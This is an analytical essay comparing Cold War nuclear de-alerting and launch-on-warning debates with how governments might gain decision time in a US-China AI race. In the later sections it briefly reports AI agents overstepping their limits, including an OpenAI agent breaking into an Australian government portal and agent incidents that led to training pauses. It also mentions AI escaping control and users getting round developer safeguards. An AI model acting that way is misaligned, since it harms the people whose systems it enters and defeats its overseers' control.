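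Blair and his co-authors wanted the United States to move first, starting with the weapons that most threatened Russian silos. It would store the warheads from its 50 MX missiles, replace 400 high-yield warheads on submarine missiles with weaker ones, disable about 500 Minuteman IIIs and keep its submarines at least 24 hours from launch. They expected Russia would then have less to fear and take similar steps. The United States would still have six submarines hidden at sea with up to 576 warheads. Russia would have between 128 and 400 warheads on two submarines, and a few more on mobile launchers in the field. They thought the two countries could do most of this within a year or two, but neither government adopted the plan.

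Blair later helped to found Global Zero, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, which brought retired officers into the argument. One was General James Cartwright, who had led US Strategic Command and chaired a Global Zero commission on reducing nuclear risks. In 2015 he and a retired Russian general, Vladimir Dvorkin, called on the United States and Russia to give up launch on warning, which they described as a Cold War relic "whose risk today far exceeds its value" (Common Dreams, 2015).

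The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions since 2007 on "decreasing the operational readiness" of nuclear weapons, including one in 2014 that 166 countries voted for. But the Assembly can only make recommendations, and the two countries with nearly all of the weapons on alert did not act on the 2014 resolution.

Two American presidents accepted much of the argument for de-alerting before they took office. Campaigning in 2000, George W. Bush said the United States should take as many weapons as possible off hair-trigger status, because keeping so many on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorised launch. As a candidate in 2008, Barack Obama called the readiness to launch at a moment's notice a dangerous relic and said he would work with Russia to end it. *Nuclear Weapons*, a campaign page archived in January 2017, still carried an appeal for supporters to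 remind the president of "his promise to end hair-trigger alert".

Neither man changed the posture. Obama's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review concluded that lowering the alert rates of missiles and submarines could make a crisis less stable, because an enemy would have a reason to attack before the United States had finished returning its forces to alert. In 2013 Obama told planners to keep the ability to launch under attack.

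### The re-alerting race

A hypothetical example illustrates what the officials feared. Countries A and B each have 300 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads for a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo.

If both forces are on full alert, attacking makes little sense. A could fire all 300 of its missiles at 150 of B's silos and destroy about 135 of them. B would have 165 missiles left and A would have none.

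Now suppose both countries have put their warheads in storage and each can re-arm 20 missiles a day. In a crisis, A starts re-arming three days before B. After five days, A has 100 missiles ready and B has 40. A fires 80 missiles at B's 40 and destroys about 36, then fires ten more at the sites where B stores its other warheads. That leaves A with ten missiles and B with four, so A has the advantage in a war that would have been a disaster for it at full alert.

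B's leaders can work this out too, so they will want to start re-arming at the first sign of trouble. A's leaders will expect that and want to start even earlier. Each country's precautions will look to the other like preparations for an attack. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear again, in a race that a three-day lead could decide. It is a serious objection to any plan that relies on missiles in silos and leaves nothing else able to retaliate.

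Submarines remove most of what A could gain by attacking. If each country has another 200 warheads at sea, where the enemy cannot find them, the same attack leaves B with 204 warheads instead of four, and A has provoked a country that can destroy it. It doesn't matter much if the submarines need a day to get ready, provided that their crews can do all of the work at sea and still receive orders. The guidance units would need to be on board, because A could destroy submarines that returned to port to collect them.

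The reply is weaker for a country with few submarines at sea. If Russia had only two on patrol and an attacker had an even chance of sinking each, the attacker would have a one-in-four chance of sinking both. De-alerting would therefore have been riskier for Russia than for the United States, which is a good reason for the Americans to have gone first.

Hoover Press' *De-alerting Strategic Forces* responds that existing forces are already prone to "break-neck re-alerting during a crisis", and that governments could design de-alerted forces to reduce the danger. It is right about existing forces. A crisis today would also set off a race, because bombers no longer stand ready to take off, submarines in port would put to sea, and mobile missiles would leave their garages. But a country that lost that race would still have hundreds of missiles ready to fire, whereas B in the example had 40. Whether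 a de-alerted force is safer depends on which weapons stay hidden while the rest are made ready.

The generals' 2015 proposal avoids the problem in another way. If both countries gave up launch on warning but left their missiles ready, they would have nothing to re-alert and so no reason to race. But the president could still launch on a false alarm, because the policy would rely on restraint, whereas removing the warheads from the missiles would force the president to wait.

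The race also lasts longer than a missile attack. In the example, A needed five days to gain its advantage, and during those days the two governments could talk, call in a mediator or agree to stop. Launch on warning gives a president about seven minutes. Someone who thinks accidents are the main danger will prefer having five days, but anyone more concerned about deliberate attack will worry that A might strike once it has the advantage.

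### Inspections and weaker deterrence

A secret head start in returning missiles to alert is the most dangerous kind, so most proposals included inspections. *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, from CISAC, Stanford's security research centre, attributes the lack of progress to these inspections, because they would be intrusive and neither side would accept them. To check an ignition switch, an inspector has to go inside an enemy's silo. Submarines present a worse problem, because revealing a submarine's location to an inspector would make it more vulnerable. Blair and colleagues hoped that electronic seals could report by satellite whether anyone had reinstalled a removed part, but their plan also relied on inspections under existing arms treaties. The last of those treaties between the United States and Russia, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

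Defenders of high alert also say that de-alerting would weaken deterrence. Publicly disabling the missiles would remove the uncertainty that Harold Brown valued, because an enemy would know the missiles were all still in their silos. Missiles that survived a first attack might also need days of work before they could fly, which would give the enemy time to find and destroy them in a second attack.

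The 1997 plan relied on 576 warheads at sea, each able to destroy the heart of a large city, to deter any attack. The disabled Minuteman missiles would still offer some protection, because an enemy would have to attack about 500 silos to destroy them. If the threat to destroy cities is enough to deter an attack, the United States could have de-alerted its silo-based missiles with little loss of deterrence. Planners who think deterrence also requires the ability to strike military targets quickly would see a much greater loss. Obama's officials rejected de-alerting because they feared a re-alerting race, so they did not have to settle that dispute.

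### Podvig's alternative

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, wanted to prevent accidental launches but thought most proposed remedies would fail or make matters worse. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) first examined a proposal to leave the United States and Russia with only about 500 warheads each on alert. Some supporters believed that forces of that size could not carry out a disarming first strike, so nobody would need to launch on warning. But Podvig's calculations suggested that if the two countries kept reducing their forces in the same way, fewer Russian missiles would survive an American attack than in 2005, and Russia would still want to launch quickly.

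Podvig also opposed the popular proposal to help Russia repair its warning system. Missiles from American submarines could reach Moscow in 15 minutes or less, and Russia might not have confirmation from both satellites and radars until 10 to 17 minutes before impact. Soviet planners had therefore assumed that an attack would come only in a crisis, when they would already have had time to disperse their forces and move their leaders to bunkers. He argued that in peacetime, Russian officers had no plan that relied on the warning system and little faith in it, which made them less likely to believe a false alarm. Better equipment would make them trust the system more, perhaps more than it deserved.

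Blair and colleagues had seen the same decay as a growing danger. The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because an officer's response to a poor warning system may depend on the circumstances. On a quiet day, an officer who distrusts the satellites will probably wait, as Petrov did in 1983. In a crisis, the same officer might already expect an attack, and a poor system would give him little evidence to counter his fears. Podvig replied that leaders should understand the risks of a crisis, including the risk of bad warning, before they enter one. That is reasonable to ask of leaders, but they can't be counted on to do it.

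Podvig's own proposal was to take weapons off alert in secret. A missile with a disabled engine cannot launch by accident, whether or not a foreign inspector has verified that it is disabled. If each country sometimes restored its forces to full alert, also in secret, an enemy could never know when it was safe to attack. There would be no visible race to put weapons back on alert in a crisis, and nothing to negotiate. He thought the method would mainly affect land-based missiles, because bombers and submarines on patrol were already off high alert in practice.

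Secrecy solves the verification problem, but each country would have to assume that the other was ready to fire, so the fear of attack would remain. The method would also offer the least protection in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm. Suppose a government keeps its missiles off alert 90 percent of the time. If false alarms came at random, nine in ten would be harmless. But the government would probably choose a crisis for the other 10 percent.

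### American and Russian postures in 2026

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2026. Nearly all were American or Russian, and the rest were British or French. In 1997, Blair and his co-authors counted more than 5,000 warheads that the United States and Russia could fire within half an hour. The two counts may not use quite the same definition, but the fall is large. It came mostly from smaller arsenals, since neither country has made its missiles slower to launch.

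American policy is still essentially Reagan's compromise of 1981. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review again said that the United States kept the ability to launch on warning without relying on it. In 1997 a White House official had gone further, saying the policy was to retaliate only after detonations confirmed an attack. The replacement for the silo-based Minuteman III is years late, so the old missile must now serve until at least 2050.

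Russia's declared policy is more explicit about warning. In the principles of nuclear deterrence that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, one of the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons is reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to attack Russia or its allies. The principles therefore allow Russia to launch before anything has exploded, but don't require it to, and outsiders still have to guess how far Russian commanders rely on this option.

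### China's move towards launch on warning

For most of its nuclear history, China kept its forces roughly as advocates of de-alerting wanted. It owned about 200 warheads, stored them apart from the missiles and promised never to use them first. It planned to ride out an attack, so it had little need for warning satellites or for a leader who could decide within minutes.

The Pentagon thinks this is changing. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) assesses that China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards a capability it calls "early warning counterstrike", which is similar to launch on warning. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. Large radars can probably confirm the alert. In December 2024 Chinese crews fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training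 centre, as they would have to in a real launch on warning. The Pentagon also believes China has put missiles into more than 100 of its new silos.

The Pentagon assessed that the silos held missiles, not that the missiles had warheads mounted on them, though TaiwanPlus described them as "nuclear-armed". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and that perhaps 34 were on missiles in January, with considerable uncertainty. Kristensen and Korda give the same figure, but this is hardly independent support, because Hans Kristensen worked on both estimates. A missile without its warhead cannot take part in a nuclear launch on warning. If the estimates are right, China has been building the parts of a launch-on-warning posture but does not yet operate most of its force that way.

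The Chinese government rejects the Pentagon's account without quite denying its substance. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Pentagon's Claim of China's ICBM a Pretext for US to Upgrade Nuclear*, report the Foreign Ministry's position that Washington wants an excuse to improve its own weapons. In a white paper a month earlier, China had said that it keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires and stands by its promise of no first use. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that the same white paper mentions improvements in early warning, command and "rapid response". This is consistent with the American claim, though Liang thinks it falls short of confirming it.

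China could launch on a true warning without breaking its promise of no first use, as Chinese military textbooks have implied since 2013. But if the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake.

Independent analysts mostly agree with the Pentagon that China is moving towards launch on warning. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a study from an American weapons laboratory's research centre, finds that China is "likely adopting" the posture, but is less sure what form it will take, including how much confirmation China would require and how far its leaders would delegate the decision. According to a summary on the Polish site Defence24, David Logan and Phillip Saunders concluded in a July 2025 study for a Pentagon agency that China now has the sensors, ready forces and chain of command it would need.

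China's warning system still looks fragile, because it has an estimated three to five satellites and losing one might blind the whole system. If a missile from an American submarine took 15 minutes to arrive and the alert took four, China would have 11 minutes to assess the warning, reach its leader, decide and launch. The American procedure takes about 16 minutes to reach and brief the president and carry out the order, not counting time for the decision. China would have to be much faster or let someone below the top leader decide. Delegating the decision would be hard to reconcile with the Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army.

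### Why a country would choose less time

China's leaders have not explained why they would accept these risks, and Cheng writes that outside scholars disagree about the reasons. Some think China is acting out of fear that too few of its weapons would survive an attack and get through American missile defences. Others give more weight to a possible war over Taiwan, to Xi Jinping's ambitions for the country or to the lack of open debate around him.

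The fear about survival fits China's forces. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, about 85 percent of the warheads assigned to Chinese forces are for land-based missiles, and only 72 of 601 are for submarines. A government in that position can build more submarines and learn to hide them, which takes decades, or it can prepare to fire its land-based missiles before it loses them. Keeping warheads in storage made China's forces slower to use but safer, which was acceptable while China expected enough of them to survive. If it no longer expects this, storage looks less prudent and more vulnerable to attack.

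Vulnerability cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States has kept its own short decision window despite having hundreds of warheads safely at sea. Its reasons are the belief that uncertainty deters attack, the fear of a re-alerting race and, as Podvig noted, the reluctance of armed forces to let anyone restrict how they operate. The danger of an accident has had less influence, because false alarms that end harmlessly make the posture look safe, while generals can imagine an attack they couldn't answer if they gave up a quick launch.

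The editors of Scientific American (2017) suggested that taking American missiles off high alert might dissuade China from putting its own on a hair trigger. The United States did not do this, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

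## Ways to give leaders more time in an AI race

A government facing a rival's AI takeoff must detect it, confirm it and act on it, and its leaders can decide only in the time left over. Slowing the takeoff would give them more time, and better communication and verification would make detection and confirmation quicker. A government can also prepare so that missing the deadline would do less harm. Submarines do this for a president who waits to retaliate, because they can survive a first strike. Automating the response, or delegating it to people below the leader, would also save time, but it would remove the chance to catch an error.

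### Slowing the takeoff

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to gain "an extra year or two". His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" both argued for slower progress. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

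Evaluators could help leaders detect an acceleration sooner, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. METR confirmed Anthropic's acceleration thirteen months after it began, and evaluators with permanent access might need less time. A slower pace is harder to arrange, because a company that holds back alone may fall behind. American companies would need each other's agreement, and then some assurance about China.

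How much an extra year would help depends on when it comes. In the invented example, everything except the decision took eight months, so a six-month takeoff left the government two months short. If the takeoff lasted eighteen months, leaders would have ten months to decide. A year's delay before the takeoff starts would not slow the takeoff, so it would help only if governments used the year to prepare.

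Developers briefly paused some of their work in 2026 in response to safety problems. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after further incidents involving its agents, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

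A company can stop quickly when it wants to. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and nobody was trying to slow the whole field. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved nearly twice as fast as before over a year that included its pause.

### Who restarts first

Taking missiles off alert can lead to a race to put them back on alert, and pausing AI projects can lead to a similar race to restart them. Each side may fear that the other will restart first, and so restart early to avoid falling behind.

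Suppose American and Chinese developers stop at the same point and one of them secretly starts again. If the other takes two months to find out, it's two months behind. That would matter little at today's pace, but if both had stopped just before a tenfold acceleration, two months would bring as much progress as twenty do now. The advantage of cheating therefore grows as the projects get closer to a takeoff. A pause would be easier to keep if it began early, when a head start is worth little, but governments also have the least reason to want one then.

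Restarting AI training would be harder to detect than re-arming a missile. Satellite images can show crews returning warheads to their silos, but they can't show whether a data centre has resumed training. Companies could also keep buying chips during the pause and restart with more computing power than they had when they stopped. An agreement would have to limit the chips or let inspectors check how they were used.

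The fear of a restart would be easier to tolerate if the side that restarted second could still protect itself. In the re-alerting example, submarines provided that protection.

### The case for going faster

In a newsletter, RAND described the usual argument against slowing down, which is that each country may fear giving the other a decisive edge. The American government takes this view. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). President Trump agreed to an AI alert system with Xi Jinping in September, but The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

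A large lead would give the United States time. A country a year ahead could spend six months on safety and still be first. A country four months ahead, which is roughly the lead that the comparison of open and closed models suggests, would have much less time for safety. But a lead gives time only to the leader, and it worsens the position of the rival, which is the country deciding whether to attack.

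Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster development of AGI could enhance stability. In the RAND and Perry World House volume on the AGI race, she and colleagues consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid race itself. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, slowing down would prolong it.

In a hypothetical example where the chance of a preventive war is 2 percent in each month before AGI, a twelve-month wait carries a risk of about 22 percent and a twenty-four-month wait about 38 percent. If the slower pace also halved the monthly risk to 1 percent, the longer wait would carry a risk of about 21 percent, almost the same as the shorter one. A slowdown that doubles the length of the dangerous period therefore has to cut the monthly risk by more than half to be worthwhile.

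Slowing AI development might give leaders more time, if governments used the delay to set up inspections and strengthen their defences. The case for hurrying also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when AGI arrives. A rival frightened of AGI would probably be at least as frightened of the superintelligence that might follow, so the ambiguous period could shift to the next stage. The case for hurrying is strongest if AGI turns out to be less decisive than people feared and everyone can see this soon after it arrives.

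### Riding out the arrival of AGI

A country that can't count on slowing the race could try to make the outcome less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage, is a serious risk to American security. Their strategy would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They want to deter conflict without disrupting technological progress, and to give leaders as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI.

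An anonymous blog post, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), describes the strategy in more detail, though only at second hand. It lists protected and duplicated infrastructure, dispersed sites, and protection for key people. It also describes two proposed government bodies, a National Intelligence Center for AI that would watch for dangerous military uses of AI and a Strategic AI Response Agency that would speed up work on countermeasures.

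The same post praises the paper's case against sprinting to AGI. A sprint succeeds only if the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, they last, no rival attacks in the meantime, and society copes with the disruption. Even if each condition independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Rideout's main attraction is that it needs no agreement with China. But the American government would need the cooperation of its own AI companies, which would have to pay for spare capacity and stronger protection in the middle of a race. According to the blog post, this would probably not be cheap.

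The post also argues that Frelinger and Mueller are inconsistent about intelligence, because they criticise MAIM for assuming that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI but rely on American analysts to spot dangerous applications of AI in time. These two tasks differ more than the post suggests. Spies and satellites have some chance of observing the testing and production of a missile defence or a network of submarine sensors, whereas a more capable model may never leave its data centre. Cyberweapons are again an exception, because making them doesn't require a factory that could be observed.

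Analysts would also have to recognise a rival's programme early enough to counter it. Suppose a rival needs 24 months to turn an AI breakthrough into a working missile defence. American agencies recognise the programme after 10 months, and designing decoys to defeat it takes another 12, so the decoys are ready two months before they are needed. If AI cuts the rival's time to 12 months, the decoys arrive ten months late, unless American engineers have AI that speeds up their work as well. Rideout cannot ignore the race entirely, because a country that fell far behind in AI would also fall behind in developing countermeasures.

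The most serious objection in the blog post is that self-improving AI might increase the leader's advantage faster than anyone could adapt, so that riding out the transition would "merely postpone strategic irrelevance". This could happen if AI quickly produced usable weapons. But if new weapons still took years to build, a country that had prepared would have a reasonable chance of keeping up.

### What plays the part of the submarine

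A president can safely wait before launching because submarines can retaliate even after the silos are destroyed. The same submarines may be the closest thing leaders have to that protection in an AI race. A summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* argues that even a state with a massive lead in AGI could not fully impose its will on a country able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It notes that the United States is fifteen times wealthier than Russia, but the threat of nuclear reprisal limits what it can make Russia do.

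AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues the opposite. The disagreement depends largely on whether AI could find the submarines.

A secure nuclear deterrent may prevent conquest, but a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe as a response to lost export markets or a series of small cyberattacks. A country would also want power grids, hospitals and banks that keep working under attack, and enough AI of its own to defend them.

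The AI projects themselves are a poor equivalent of submarines, which protect a country's ability to retaliate. A buried or dispersed data centre may instead protect the project that frightens the rival, and once it is finished the rival will have lost its chance to interfere.

The earlier act-or-wait example shows the difference. With sabotage costing 15, the government did better to wait a month for clearer evidence, because sabotage would still have a 30 percent chance of working then. If the rival will have buried its data centres by then, that chance falls to 10 percent, and sabotage would no longer be worth its cost even if the warning proved true. In a third version, the rival builds nothing new, but the government has protected its society so well that it would lose 40 instead of 100 if the rival became dominant.

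| | Value of acting now | Value of waiting a month | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new protection | 5 | 7.5 | Wait |
| The rival is burying its data centres | 5 | 0 | Act now |
| The government has protected its own society | −7 | 0 | Do nothing |

If a country starts burying its data centres, a rival government that fears it and would otherwise have waited will attack before the work is finished. Protecting the fearful rival's data centres instead makes that government more willing to wait. This matters for Rideout because China could see a more resilient American AI ecosystem as preparation for a breakout.

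Doing the work early would reduce the problem. If the government put the chance of the rival's dominance at 10 percent instead of 50, acting now would be worth 4 − 15 = −11, so it would leave the construction site alone. It would also help if both countries became more resilient at about the same time. Frightened governments are unlikely to arrange this, but it wouldn't require either of them to admit an inspector.

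### Mazarr's alternative to threats

Mazarr also wants an equivalent of guaranteed retaliation, and he thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, but under MAIM each side would constantly threaten one. His own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts.

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They could also work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
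- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as possible about other countries' AI programmes, and get better at detecting lost control and attributing attacks.
- **Investment.** It would keep developing and using AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** It would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society to operate through disruption. Mazarr considers this the most important part.

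Unlike most of the plan, the promises require China's cooperation. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem alone. They would still be useful as a starting point for later confidence-building measures.

The plan also depends on his expectation that AI will advance gradually and unevenly. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate harms, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure or an AI system that escapes control, and he doubts that threatening to bomb another country's data centres would prevent any of them. He is probably right about harms from terrorists and accidents. But resilience built for smaller shocks might not be enough if a state were about to achieve a takeoff.

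The parts can also work against one another. Investing enough never to fall behind reassures a rival only if the rival can tell it apart from trying to get ahead, and the margin for error that each side will probably want could blur the difference. A government that hides its data centres also makes it harder for the other side to see that it is keeping its word. Current opinion does support Mazarr, who writes that, by most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't perceive an approaching moment of profound disadvantage. Those experts could change their minds after a single startling advance.

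### Promises a rival could believe

A weaker state would also be more willing to wait if it believed that the winner would leave it alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might persuade other countries of this. They define "trampling" as using an AI-enabled decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to, even when it would be easy. They think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but fear of one might still lead a country to attack.

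The promise faces the commitment problem, since an overwhelmingly powerful United States might no longer care about the penalties for breaking it. American intentions could also change if elections bring in new leaders or if having that much power changes the current ones.

An expensive gesture would not show a rival that the United States has peaceful intentions. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 15 to the United States whatever its intentions, and that an aggressive American government would gain another 50 by dominating its rivals afterwards. A peaceful government would spend up to 15 on reassurance, and an aggressive one up to 65. The aggressive government would be willing to match anything the peaceful one spent, so the rival learns nothing about American intentions from the spending.

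A penalty for breaking the promise is better. If the United States faced a penalty of 60 for trampling, even the aggressive government would do better to keep its promise. But the usual penalty is a damaged reputation, and Patell and Guest doubt that it would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could punish the United States only if it still needed them. If powerful AI raised the gain from trampling from 50 to 500, a penalty of 60 would be too small to deter the government.

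Patell and Guest consider giving a third party control of something valuable. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked its adversary, that country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment it struck its adversary. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think Washington would be very unlikely to accept anything like it today.

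The United States could also try to make trampling impossible. It might build AI systems that refuse to design the necessary weapons, or build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. There are serious technical obstacles. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Even a system that refuses to help might contribute to ordinary research with military uses, or to a successor that doesn't refuse. A rival would also need to verify that every American system it knew about was safe, and that there were no others. The second is harder to verify, and might require the United States to let outsiders track much of its computing power.

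Some more modest steps are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Presidents could appoint people with a record of restraint, and Congress could strengthen its control over the use of force. Any new law would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-enabled first strike, which might last only an afternoon and involve no soldiers. Publishing rules for AI-derived weapons could also lead rivals to think the weapons were coming.

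None of these steps would reassure a country that was certain the United States was about to trample it, but a real adversary would be unsure about several things. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it to trample the adversary. The combined danger is 12.5 percent. If American restraint reduced the last figure to 20 percent, the danger would fall to 5 percent. An adversary that would go to war over a 10 percent danger would then stay at peace, even though it still didn't trust the United States very much.

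### Making sabotage less likely to end in war

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to sabotage threatening AI projects. To keep the sabotage from escalating, they propose that rivals develop a shared understanding of the escalation ladder. If Beijing knew that Washington treated a corrupted training run as a limited warning, it would be less likely to mistake one for the start of a war. This would require both governments to discuss operations they normally deny. Describing the lower rungs as tolerable could also encourage states to use them.

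They also want developers to build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people and give the victim less reason to retaliate against a city. The owner or its government could choose a remote site without a treaty. But the attacker would also lose less by attacking. In the example above, if sabotage reduced the attacker's payoff by 5 instead of 15, acting now would be worth 15 and waiting 12.5, so a government that would have waited would attack.

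Greater transparency would let a rival check that a data centre was running ordinary services and not being used to build superintelligence. This could prevent attacks based on a false warning, which neither an escalation ladder nor a remote location can do. The owner would have to let inspectors in, and would worry that they might steal its methods or learn where to aim an attack. Inspectors can also report only on the sites they visit.

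### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI accidents. Their first attempt went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). After a 2023 summit in California, American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

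The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing talks with China until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent left out chip export controls, which had dominated the Swiss talks.

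Five days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American and Chinese statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one refers to "AI" throughout. What both statements leave out matters more than this difference. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) ("US and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents") notes that the announcement didn't give a starting date or specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

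VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wanted news to reach both leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems.

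In that last case, the channel could help a government check what was behind a cyberattack, much as radar helps it check a satellite warning. If an AI agent disrupted a Chinese military network, a prompt American message explaining that it was an accident would give Beijing a reason to wait. Beijing would have to believe the message, though, and a government that had ordered the attack could make the same claim. Technical evidence, such as records of the agent's activity, would help, but Washington might not want to share it.

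The American government would also have to know about the incident. OpenAI learned of its agent's intrusion into an Australian government portal at least six weeks after it happened. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Even then, a message can fail to reach the right people within a government, as Norway's notice of its research rocket did in Moscow in 1995.

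Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi would advance the AI talks when they met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Shared tests could eventually help each government interpret reports about the other's models, if both were willing to apply them to unreleased systems.

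Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the United States and China could agree to. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. The announced terms don't require either government to tell the other that its AI research has begun to accelerate. The channel could help a leader who has only minutes to find out whether an AI-driven cyberattack was deliberate, but a leader with months to judge a rival's takeoff would still depend mostly on spies and published figures.
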